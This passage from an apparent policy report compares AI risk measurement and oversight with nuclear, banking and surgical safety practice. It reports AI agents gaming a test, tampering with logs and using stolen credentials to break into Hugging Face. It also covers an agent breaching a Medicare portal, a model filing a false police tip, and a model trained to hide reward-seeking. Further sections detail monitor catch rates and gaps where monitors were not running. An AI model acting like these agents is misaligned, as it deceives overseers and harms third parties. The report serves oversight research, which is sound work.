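Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three at once. That cause occurs 1 time in 100. Each barrier still fails for its own reasons 9 times in 100, so the chance of three separate failures is 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.0007. Adding the 0.01 chance of the shared cause makes the total chance of a breach about 0.0107, or 1 in 93. A breach is now almost 11 times as likely, although each barrier is as reliable as before.

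If n barriers each fail with probability p, and a share b of those failures disables all the barriers at once, the chance that every barrier fails is about bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ.

| Number of barriers | No failures shared | A tenth of failures shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 10 |
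| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 10 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

If a tenth of the failures are shared, adding barriers can't bring the risk below 1 in 100. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on safeguards for generative AI, proves a general version of this limit. With three barriers, halving the shared failures would cut the risk from 1 in 93 to 1 in 171, while adding a fourth barrier would cut it only to 1 in 99. The value of the eight layers RAND calls for at SL5 therefore depends heavily on those layers being independent.

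One flaw can defeat several AI safeguards if they all rely on similar models. In February 2026 Anthropic was using Claude models to score some safety tests, review code changes and monitor Claude agents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), when similar models write software, defend it and test it, they can all miss the same flaw.

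*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) measured how often different versions of a program fail on the same input. AI agents wrote 48 versions of a missile-defense program, using different models and programming languages, and each version ran on a million test cases. At least two versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

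Ron and colleagues then grouped the programs in threes and let the majority decide each answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, but if the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one. Many of the shared errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions, so using a different model for each barrier may not help if all the models work from the same poorly written rules.

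In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) checked seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability. They tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses. They therefore argued that researchers should often favor a technique with unusual weaknesses, even if it fails more often than the others. Their analysis is theoretical, so it cannot supply the shared fraction that the formula needs.

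### How the estimates held up in nuclear power and banking

The Reactor Safety Study (1975), which Norman Rasmussen of MIT led for the NRC, was the first large probabilistic assessment of reactors. It estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. In 1978 an outside panel praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979.

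Two months later, the core at Three Mile Island partly melted. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then, so the study's estimate implied about a 1 in 40 chance of such an accident in that time. Three emergency pumps had started as designed, but workers had left valves closed after a test, so no water got through for the first eight minutes.

The US has now accumulated about 5,000 reactor-years with only one meltdown at a plant of this type. That is more than the study predicted, but even if the true rate were one per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time would be more than a fifth. The worldwide record looks worse, with about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima. However, many of the reactors in that record were of different designs, and the three Fukushima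 meltdowns were not independent, because one tsunami knocked out the backup power for all three reactors.

The Reactor Safety Study was a better guide to how accidents would happen. It found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. At Three Mile Island, water escaped through a small valve that had stuck open, and the operators misunderstood what was happening.

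Value at risk was much less accurate. Losses at the Swiss bank UBS should have exceeded its one-day estimate two or three times in 2007, but did so 29 times. The bank wrote off about $19 billion that year, mostly on securities backed by American mortgages. Its model was based on data from several years in which those securities barely lost value.

Rating agencies wrongly treated related mortgage defaults as nearly independent. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Standard & Poor's gave its top-rated bundles of mortgage debt a 0.12 percent chance of defaulting within five years, but about 28 percent of them defaulted. When house prices fell across the country, borrowers in many places stopped paying at once.

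Measuring AI risk is more like measuring mortgage risk in 2007 than measuring reactor risk. Reactors changed slowly enough for engineers to correct their estimates, but banks had moved into new products for which their old data were misleading. Data from earlier AI models are misleading in the same way whenever a lab releases a much more capable one.

### Adapting the methods to AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Capabilities are much easier to test than risks. For example, a risk threshold might limit how much a model may raise the chance of a deadly biological attack, while a capability threshold might be reached when the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

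Koessler and colleagues would therefore use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would choose an acceptable risk, model the steps from a capability to harm, and estimate how capable a model could become before the risk passed the limit. They think the resulting number should inform decisions but not determine them until estimates become more reliable.

Choosing a limit is also hard. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which different regulators' limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. The limit also depends on how broadly the regulator defines the risk. American regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from rocket launches, and later combined these into one limit of 100 in a million. If an AI regulator didn't fix the categories, a lab could make any limit easier to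 meet by dividing one danger into several.

The regulator would also have to decide what baseline to compare a new model with. If labs can include the risk from models they expect their rivals to release, each lab can argue that its own model adds little risk. All the labs could then behave recklessly while each stayed under the limit.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) describes a method for producing risk estimates. Assessors look for hazards in a system's abilities, knowledge and access, then trace chains of cause and effect forward from the system and backward from possible harms. They record their reasoning and uncertainty in a workbook so that others can challenge each step.

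*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) reduces each scenario to how often someone starts it, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it would do. Suppose criminals attempt one kind of cyberattack 200 times a year, succeed 5 percent of the time and cause $10 million of damage with each success. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If a new model raised the success rate to 8 percent, the expected damage would rise to $160 million a year, and if it also doubled the number of attempts, to $320 million.

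A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to AI-assisted hacking using estimates from human experts, and also tries language models as simulated experts. Simulated experts cost little to run, but they may all miss the same things, so their agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Siméon Campos and colleagues, 2025) turns a risk limit into rules that a lab can apply in its daily work. A company would pair each warning sign with a required level of protection. For example, if a model passed a certain score on a hacking test, the company could not proceed until its safeguards blocked a certain share of attempted misuse. It is easy to check whether a company meets these requirements, but someone still has to show that meeting them keeps the risk below the limit.

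A safety case is a structured argument like the one Ortega wants companies to write before release, and it can combine such estimates with other evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues, explains that a safety case also specifies the system and its use and defines what would count as safe enough. That definition can be a number, but a lab might instead argue that a model is no more dangerous than models already in public use.

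### What Anthropic's risk reports measure

Companies' published frameworks rely mostly on capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives them low scores against criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company can meet one of these criteria by stating the most risk it would accept, even without a number. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for "a strong argument" that particular catastrophes are unlikely.

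Anthropic has gone further than most in publishing such arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), Bowman says the analysis took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people.

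Anthropic's February 2026 report also rates overall risks in words but gives numbers for some of their components. In one trial, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 percent, or about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic's threshold for concern was 2.8 times, but the 63 percent had a margin of error of 13 points, so the true ratio could be on either side. Every plan also contained critical errors, and Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to infer from such a test how much a model would help a real attacker.

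Anthropic also tested the AI monitor that watches its coding agents, and the monitor caught 91 percent of 187 staged attacks. An agent's chance of escaping notice also depends on how often the monitor runs and how its alerts are handled, so a fault tree would need a failure rate for each step. For most employees, the monitor runs on at least 10 percent of the agents' code edits and commands, although it also reads earlier actions. It raises about 10,000 alerts a week. A second model, which Anthropic did not test in the same way, removes common false alarms, and a researcher reads summaries of the rest and about 20 full records.

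An estimate can also be wrong because a barrier is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The February report listed those filters among the company's protections during that period.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Readers can't tell from these ratings whether the company thought the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

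The August report divides risk as an engineer would, into the chance that a model is misaligned, the harm this would cause and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. He also points out that much of the argument assumes that models cannot scheme undetected, and that Anthropic admits many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The safety case is therefore vulnerable to a common-cause failure.

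METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating of the risk from AI automating research. If Anthropic had given a range of probabilities, METR could have said which part of the range it doubted.

### Are rough numbers better than none?

The main objection to numerical limits is that AI risks lack a stable failure rate, because attackers adapt and a new model may have abilities no earlier model had. The NRC recognized part of this problem in 1986, when it left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. The NRC instead uses a design basis threat for attackers, which does not depend on how often attacks will occur.

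Labs have an advantage over reactor engineers because they can run a model hundreds of thousands of times. If a model never failed in 300,000 tests, the lab could be about 95 percent confident that the model's failure rate was below 1 in 100,000. Accidents also provide data. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations and hacked real websites in three of those cases, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. But such rates apply only if future use resembles the tests. It will not if an attacker searches for the rare input that works, or if the model recognizes the tests.

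Weak estimates can do harm if they look precise. The Reactor Safety Study's executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from falling meteorites, which made nuclear power sound safer than the evidence could show. Labs would also have a reason to choose low figures. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different outsiders estimate separate steps, so that no one can easily adjust the final estimate. That helps with bias, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) identifies the links between steps as one of the hardest things to model, and people who each see only one step are likely to miss a cause that affects several.

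Supporters of rough estimates reply that a lab accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it writes that level down. Critics can find the step they disagree with in a published estimate, and later events can prove the estimate wrong. If one expert thinks a safeguard fails 1 time in 10 and another thinks 1 time in 1,000, they know to test that safeguard next.

The reply is a persuasive reason to publish estimates, but not to let a model's release depend on whether its estimated risk of catastrophe is just above or below 1 in 100,000. The error in the estimate could easily be larger than the gap between the estimate and the limit. Regulators could set firm limits today on things that labs can measure directly, such as the share of agents' actions that nobody monitors, the share of staged attacks that a monitor misses, or how long a safeguard can be off before someone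 notices.

### Stress tests for AI labs

Stress tests avoid the hardest part of measuring risk, which is estimating how likely a scenario is. In 2009 the Federal Reserve and other agencies tested the 19 largest American bank holding companies against a deeper recession than most forecasters expected. The agencies found that ten of the companies needed a total of $75 billion more capital. The results helped restore confidence in the banks, partly because the government had promised to supply the money if investors would not.

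An AI regulator could similarly tell a lab to assume that a thief has published its best model's weights, or that every copy of a model has begun trying to disable its monitors. The lab would have to show how soon it would notice, what the copies could reach and who could stop them. It could rehearse parts of these scenarios on its own systems. A scenario in which every copy of a model fails at once would also test directly for shared causes of failure, so nobody would have to guess what fraction of failures they produce.

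But a stress test is only as good as its scenario. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (W. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, 2015) describes how the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies, tested them against a severe fall in house prices but did not update the test's underlying model as mortgages became riskier. The companies kept passing until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. An AI regulator would need to revise its scenarios with each generation of AI models, and keep some of them secret so that labs could not prepare only for the test.

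Labs also have no equivalent of bank capital, which a bank can raise after failing a stress test and which absorbs losses from almost any source. A lab would have to repair the particular safeguard that failed, or keep the model away from anything it could damage until the repair was done.

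## How often inspections and audits find serious problems

Nobody knows what share of serious problems nuclear and bank inspectors find. Problems they miss usually stay hidden until they cause an accident, and few people outside the company hear about the ones they catch early. The best-known failures are therefore a biased sample of serious problems, though investigators have studied them closely enough to explain what went wrong.

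### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle on the reactor's lid when the nozzle moved. Leaking boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to control the nuclear reaction, had eaten a football-sized hole through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. The NRC later estimated that the plant's condition had created about a 1 in 170 chance of core damage over the previous year, 60 times its benchmark.

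The acid had been leaking for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. GAO found in 2004 that the inspectors had known about several warning signs. For example, rusty particles were clogging air filters so quickly that workers changed them every couple of days instead of about once a month. But nobody had trained the inspectors to recognize how badly boric acid can corrode a reactor, and they did not connect the clogged filters with the lid. The NRC rated the plant green in every category until workers found the hole.

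The company made the inspectors' job harder by giving the NRC misleading information about how thoroughly it had examined the lid. It later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

The NRC also had a chance to act sooner. In August 2001, after other plants found cracked nozzles, it asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until the plant's next refueling shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but agreed to let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general concluded that concern about the company's costs had strongly influenced this decision, and that the NRC had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before acting. Licensing places the burden of proof on the company, but that burden had shifted to the regulator once the reactor was running.

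### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee stores weapons-grade uranium for the Energy Department, which oversees the site itself. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the uranium storage building, where they painted slogans on the wall and hammered at the concrete.

Sensors detected the intruders, but the guards were used to false alarms. A camera that should have shown them had been broken for about six months. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work. The department's inspector general also found that federal officials had largely relied on the site's contractors to assess their own performance, an approach known as "eyes on, hands off".

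Even a mock attack can give misleading results if the people being tested know the plan in advance. Guards at Y-12 did unusually well in a mock attack in 2003, but the inspector general later found that some of them had seen computer simulations of the attack plans beforehand.

One of the few actual failure rates comes from commercial nuclear plants. In the 1990s, the NRC staged mock attacks and found significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants it tested, even though the plants had approved security plans and months of notice. The mock attacks evidently revealed a lot that reviewing the plans on paper had missed.

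### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling bonds. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

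The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision that April. Its examiners had seen many of the problems, as this timeline shows.

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings about the bank's ability to raise cash in a crisis |
| May 2022 | Issued three findings about weak risk management and board oversight |
| August 2022 | Lowered the bank's management rating and began work on an informal enforcement agreement |
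| November 2022 | Criticized the bank's model of its interest-rate risk |
| March 2023 | Had 31 findings still open, about three times as many as at similar banks, and no agreement in place when the bank failed |

According to the review, supervisors did not force the bank to fix these problems partly because they underestimated the danger. They still rated the bank's handling of interest-rate risk as satisfactory in 2022, although its own tests had repeatedly shown too much of this risk since 2017. In April 2022, managers changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits in the bank, which removed the excess from the test results. JPMorgan's new risk model had made its losses look smaller in much the same way ten years earlier.

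Supervisors also moved slowly, and were still working on the enforcement agreement seven months after they started. Staff told the reviewers that in recent years they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Congress and the Federal Reserve had also relaxed the rules for banks of this size.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve official who led the review, favored tougher regulation, so he had a reason to emphasize lax policy. But GAO also concluded that regulators had identified the bank's weaknesses and failed to escalate them in time.

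### Tests with planted flaws

Researchers can measure how often checkers succeed by planting flaws and counting how many the checkers find. They cannot learn this rate from accidents. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 security flaws, 29 of which a remote scan could in principle detect. They had six companies scan it for compliance with the card industry's security standard. After each scan, they fixed only what the company required and repeated the scan until the shop passed.

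| Scanner | On the card industry's approved list? | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 (same technology) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners missed that the shop's login page sent passwords without encryption, a flaw that should lead to automatic failure. They also missed other kinds of flaws, even though network records showed they had tested for them extensively. One scanner sent the shop more than 147,000 requests.

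The scanners also passed the shop despite finding serious flaws. Scanners 1 and 4 found 17 flaws but required the researchers to fix only 10. All six detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, but only two treated this as a reason to fail the shop. Merchants choose and pay their scanning companies, so a strict scanner may lose customers to a lenient one.

Rahaman and colleagues also checked 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86 percent had at least one flaw that should have kept them from passing a scan. The sites were probably less dangerous than that figure suggests, because the most common flaw takes some effort to exploit. The 63 percent of sites with this flaw failed to check whether anyone had tampered with code loaded from other websites. The researchers also assumed, for most of the sites, that they had passed a scan. More worryingly, 14 percent of the sites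 allowed unencrypted connections for sensitive information.

The study did not test the on-site audits that large merchants must undergo. Those audits can also fail. The retailer Target was certified as compliant when thieves stole the details of 40 million cards in 2013.

Companies that check themselves tend to overstate their compliance. Audits exposed this among defense contractors, and Mitch and colleagues describe the same pattern in health care. The government at first relied mainly on self-assessments there and seldom audited an organization unless someone had complained. When it began auditing a sample of organizations, it found widespread violations. Only 14 percent of the health providers and insurers audited in 2016 and 2017 had adequately analyzed the risks to their electronic records. Some of the violations were probably honest mistakes, since small providers said they lacked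 the expertise to do the analysis.

An audit can also be too narrow to reveal much. In 2024 the health department's inspector general found that the department's audits had covered only 8 of 180 requirements.

These comparisons are good evidence against relying on a lab's own word. They do not prove that audited companies suffer fewer break-ins, because there is too little public data on that.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues also planted a flaw, in this case by training an AI model to seek high scores from a faulty grading system and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams that did not know what the flaw was tried to find it. The three that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Four teams are a small sample, but the result supports giving evaluators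 more access.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It had put the agents in separate, closed environments, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their answers, and tried to tamper with logs. Agents also used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to learn more about how the test was scored.

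OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR researchers and Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, spent six days in OpenAI's offices. They state at the start of their August report, reposted by beSpacific (2026), that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they pointed out.

But the investigators faced other limits. OpenAI chose the period they would examine, July 7 to 13, although the agents' misbehavior began earlier and continued afterward. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They also had far more text than three people could read, so they relied on OpenAI's models to analyze it. The model they used most had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, a model analyzing the text described an agent's malicious action without making clear that it was malicious.

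METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Investigators would try to find out why the agents misbehaved and how training had led them to do so.

### Why testing the finished model was not enough

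Testing a product just before it goes on sale works well when the main danger is to the buyer, as with the crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys that METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives as examples. But an AI model can cause harm before it is released, as soon as a company starts using it internally.

Apollo Research is right that testing only finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because such tests cannot prevent harm a model does before it is finished.

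Running the same tests earlier might not have prevented the break-in, because an evaluator who tested one agent at a time would not have seen hundreds of them cooperating. Realistic tests of hacking ability are also expensive. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that his team would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. An AI company suggested that its model could instead search the open internet for new flaws, which would have made the test dangerous to others.

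Embedded evaluators might have done better by asking where OpenAI's safeguards were running. OpenAI's technical report on the incident concludes that the safeguards it uses for public products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe. OpenAI was not using those safeguards where the problem arose. An evaluator could find that gap with a list of the places where agents ran and the monitors that covered each one, without understanding the model's hidden motives.

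Apollo Research sells evaluations, so it has an interest in labs buying more of them. It acknowledges that developers know much more about their own training runs than outsiders can learn, but thinks outsiders can compensate by specializing in detecting scheming and drawing on what they learn at several companies. However, inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had broad access and still did not recognize what the clogged filters meant.

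### Late reports to the authorities

Governments sometimes learned about AI incidents months after they happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

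A company may report an incident late because it did not notice it or because it noticed and kept quiet. New York's 72-hour deadline, which takes effect in January, lets the state punish a company that keeps quiet, but it does little about incidents the company has not discovered, which only better monitoring can address. The two incidents might also fall outside the state laws, which mainly cover events involving catastrophic risk, death or injury. The NRC, by contrast, requires reports of many events that hurt nobody.

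### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about contact with METR.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain exactly what the researchers had done. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details.

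Balesni had been working with people at other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

There is too little public evidence to tell who is right. OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason to enforce its rules, since an employee who shares too much with an outsider can expose valuable secrets. But the researchers feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made their colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot be sure what they can safely tell an evaluator.

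Federal law forbids nuclear plants to punish employees for reporting safety problems to the NRC, and forbids banks to punish employees for reporting possible violations to bank regulators. California's SB 53 protects some AI lab employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it may not cover reports to METR, which is a private organization. A law requiring embedded evaluators would need to give similar protection to employees who speak to them.

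### Why checking failed

Inspections and audits can fail because inspectors or auditors miss a problem, don't understand it, or can't make anyone fix it. Most of the failures above had more than one of these causes.

| Case | Did not see | Saw but did not understand | Knew but did not force a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | Inspectors did not see the hole | They did not connect the clogged filters with the lid | NRC staff suspected cracks but let the plant keep running |
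| Y-12 | Federal officials relied on contractors' assessments | Guards dismissed the alarms and the hammering | Nobody fixed the camera for months |
| Silicon Valley Bank | | Supervisors underestimated the interest-rate risk | 31 findings remained open |
| Card scanners | All six missed the unencrypted logins | | Most passed the shop with an exposed database |
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI did not use its product safeguards where the agents ran | An AI analyst played down a malicious act | METR could recommend changes but not order them |
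| Late incident reports | Governments did not know about the incidents | | |

METR is the only checker in the last column that clearly lacked the power to act. The NRC could have closed Davis-Besse, the Federal Reserve could have restricted Silicon Valley Bank, and the scanning companies could have refused to pass the shop. They hesitated because they wanted more proof, worried about the cost to the company, or had a commercial reason to be lenient. Legal authority would give METR the power to act, but it doesn't necessarily stop a checker from hesitating for these reasons.

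The proposed arrangements for AI address different causes.

| Arrangement | What checkers could see | Could they understand it? | Could they force a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Published frameworks and reported incidents | Depends on the new office's staff | The state can seek fines |
| White House Accord auditors | Controls that the company lets them examine | Depends on the auditor | No |
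| METR at Anthropic | Much of the company's internal work | Often, but the team is small | No |
| OpenAI's assessors | Selected models, records and staff | Often, on narrow questions | No |
| Industry certification (FASSO) | Whatever the audit covers | Probably, with help from industry engineers | Only by withdrawing a certificate |
| Ortega's incident regime | Reported incidents, including near misses | Depends on the agency's investigators | Yes |
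| SAFE-AI | Results of audits, inspections and test attacks | Depends on government hiring | Yes, through fines and orders to stop work |
| MONITOR Act | Models awaiting approval | Depends on government hiring | Yes, by blocking release |
| SAFE AI Act evaluators | Work inside the company | Depends on government hiring | Yes, through the regulator |

Embedded evaluators are the best remedy for problems that outsiders cannot see, provided they can choose where to look. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI covers training, testing and internal use, so it at least reaches the stages that tests of finished models miss. The government plans offer stronger enforcement, but they could repeat the mistake at Davis-Besse if agencies cannot hire people who recognize the problems they see. Only the SAFE AI Act combines evaluators inside the company with a regulator that can act on their findings.

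Regulators could copy the card-scanning experiment to measure how well these checkers do their jobs. A lab could secretly switch off a monitor in one test environment, or insert a model that it knows has a hidden goal, and see whether the evaluators notice. A senior official or director would have to know about the test so that nobody mistook it for a real failure.

Automatic rules can help when people hesitate to act. A reactor crew, for example, must shut down the reactor when it cannot repair required equipment in time. An AI rule could require a lab to pause its agents whenever their monitor stops working. But such rules must be based on the right measurements. Since 1991, American law has required regulators to step in when a bank's capital falls below set levels. Silicon Valley Bank's official capital stayed well above those levels until the bank failed, because the calculation left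 out most of the losses on its bonds.

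## What happened when safety practices moved between other industries

Hospitals, oil companies and armed forces have borrowed safety practices from other industries. Their experience is the most direct evidence on whether a practice still works after it moves, but few of them measured the results well.

In *Learning from Abroad* (2000), the political scientists David Dolowitz and David Marsh describe three ways that copying a policy can fail. A transfer is uninformed if the borrower does not understand how the original works. It is incomplete if the borrower leaves out something that made the original succeed, and inappropriate if the borrower's circumstances are too different. They wrote about governments copying one another, but industries can make the same mistakes.

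### Pilots' checklists in the operating room

Pilots began using written checklists in the 1930s, after a prototype Boeing bomber crashed because its crew forgot to release a lock on the controls. Under the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist for surgery, the team stops before the anesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, and confirms basic points aloud, such as the patient's identity and whether someone has given antibiotics. Team members also introduce themselves by name and role. Harvard Medical School's *Simple surgical checklist cuts deaths 40 percent* compares the routine to that of an airplane crew.

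Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals, from Seattle to a rural district in Tanzania. Deaths fell by almost half. Hospitals around the world quickly adopted it, and from July 2010 Ontario's health ministry made hospitals report publicly how often they used it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared results across the province before and after hospitals adopted the checklist.

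| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 pilot sites in 8 countries | 101 in Ontario |
| Size | 7,688 patients | 215,711 procedures |
| How the checklist arrived | A local leader at each site, with training and a visit from the researchers | Public reporting requirement; each hospital arranged its own training |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
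| Complications, before and after | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

Both of the Ontario changes were small enough to be due to chance. The study was large, so it is good evidence that the checklist did not halve deaths there. But its margin of error includes a reduction in deaths of up to about a fifth, which would still save many lives.

Most of the Ontario patients went home the same day and so had a low risk of dying, but this does not explain the difference between the studies. Among patients who stayed in the hospital, the death rate in Ontario fell only from 1.71 to 1.58 percent, even though it started at about the same level as in the eight-hospital study.

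Some of the eight hospitals had more basic problems to fix. At one, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 percent, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. Another hospital already took all six safety measures the researchers tracked in 94 percent of cases. That figure did not change, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. Better teamwork may have helped, or staff may have been more careful because they knew they were being studied. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference, but staff knew about the study even when nobody was watching.

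Hospitals in Ontario may also have ticked the boxes without using the checklist properly. They reported using it in at least 98 percent of operations, but The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014) reports that Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, found that figure hard to believe. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39 percent of operations after it became mandatory. Patients whose teams completed it were much less likely to die, but teams probably skip steps most often in emergencies, when patients are already in greater danger.

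Poor training is a common explanation for the Ontario result, and probably a partial one. The province did not require surgical teams to train together, but 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational program or made some other special effort, so a lack of any training cannot be the whole explanation.

Later reviews have not settled whether surgical checklists reduce complications after surgery. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American program in which infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 percent, while the infection rate for all surgery hardly changed. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* covers 13 studies, none of which assigned the checklist at random.

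Stronger evidence comes from a trial that Arvid Haugen and colleagues published in 2015. They introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, so that departments still waiting served as a comparison. The complication rate fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary checklist program that included coaching and team training. Their death rate after inpatient surgery fell from 3.38 percent in 2010 to 2.84 percent in 2013, while the rate at the state's other hospitals rose slightly. The hospitals that finished the program may have been better managed anyway, but the result fits the idea that the checklist works when teams want to use it.

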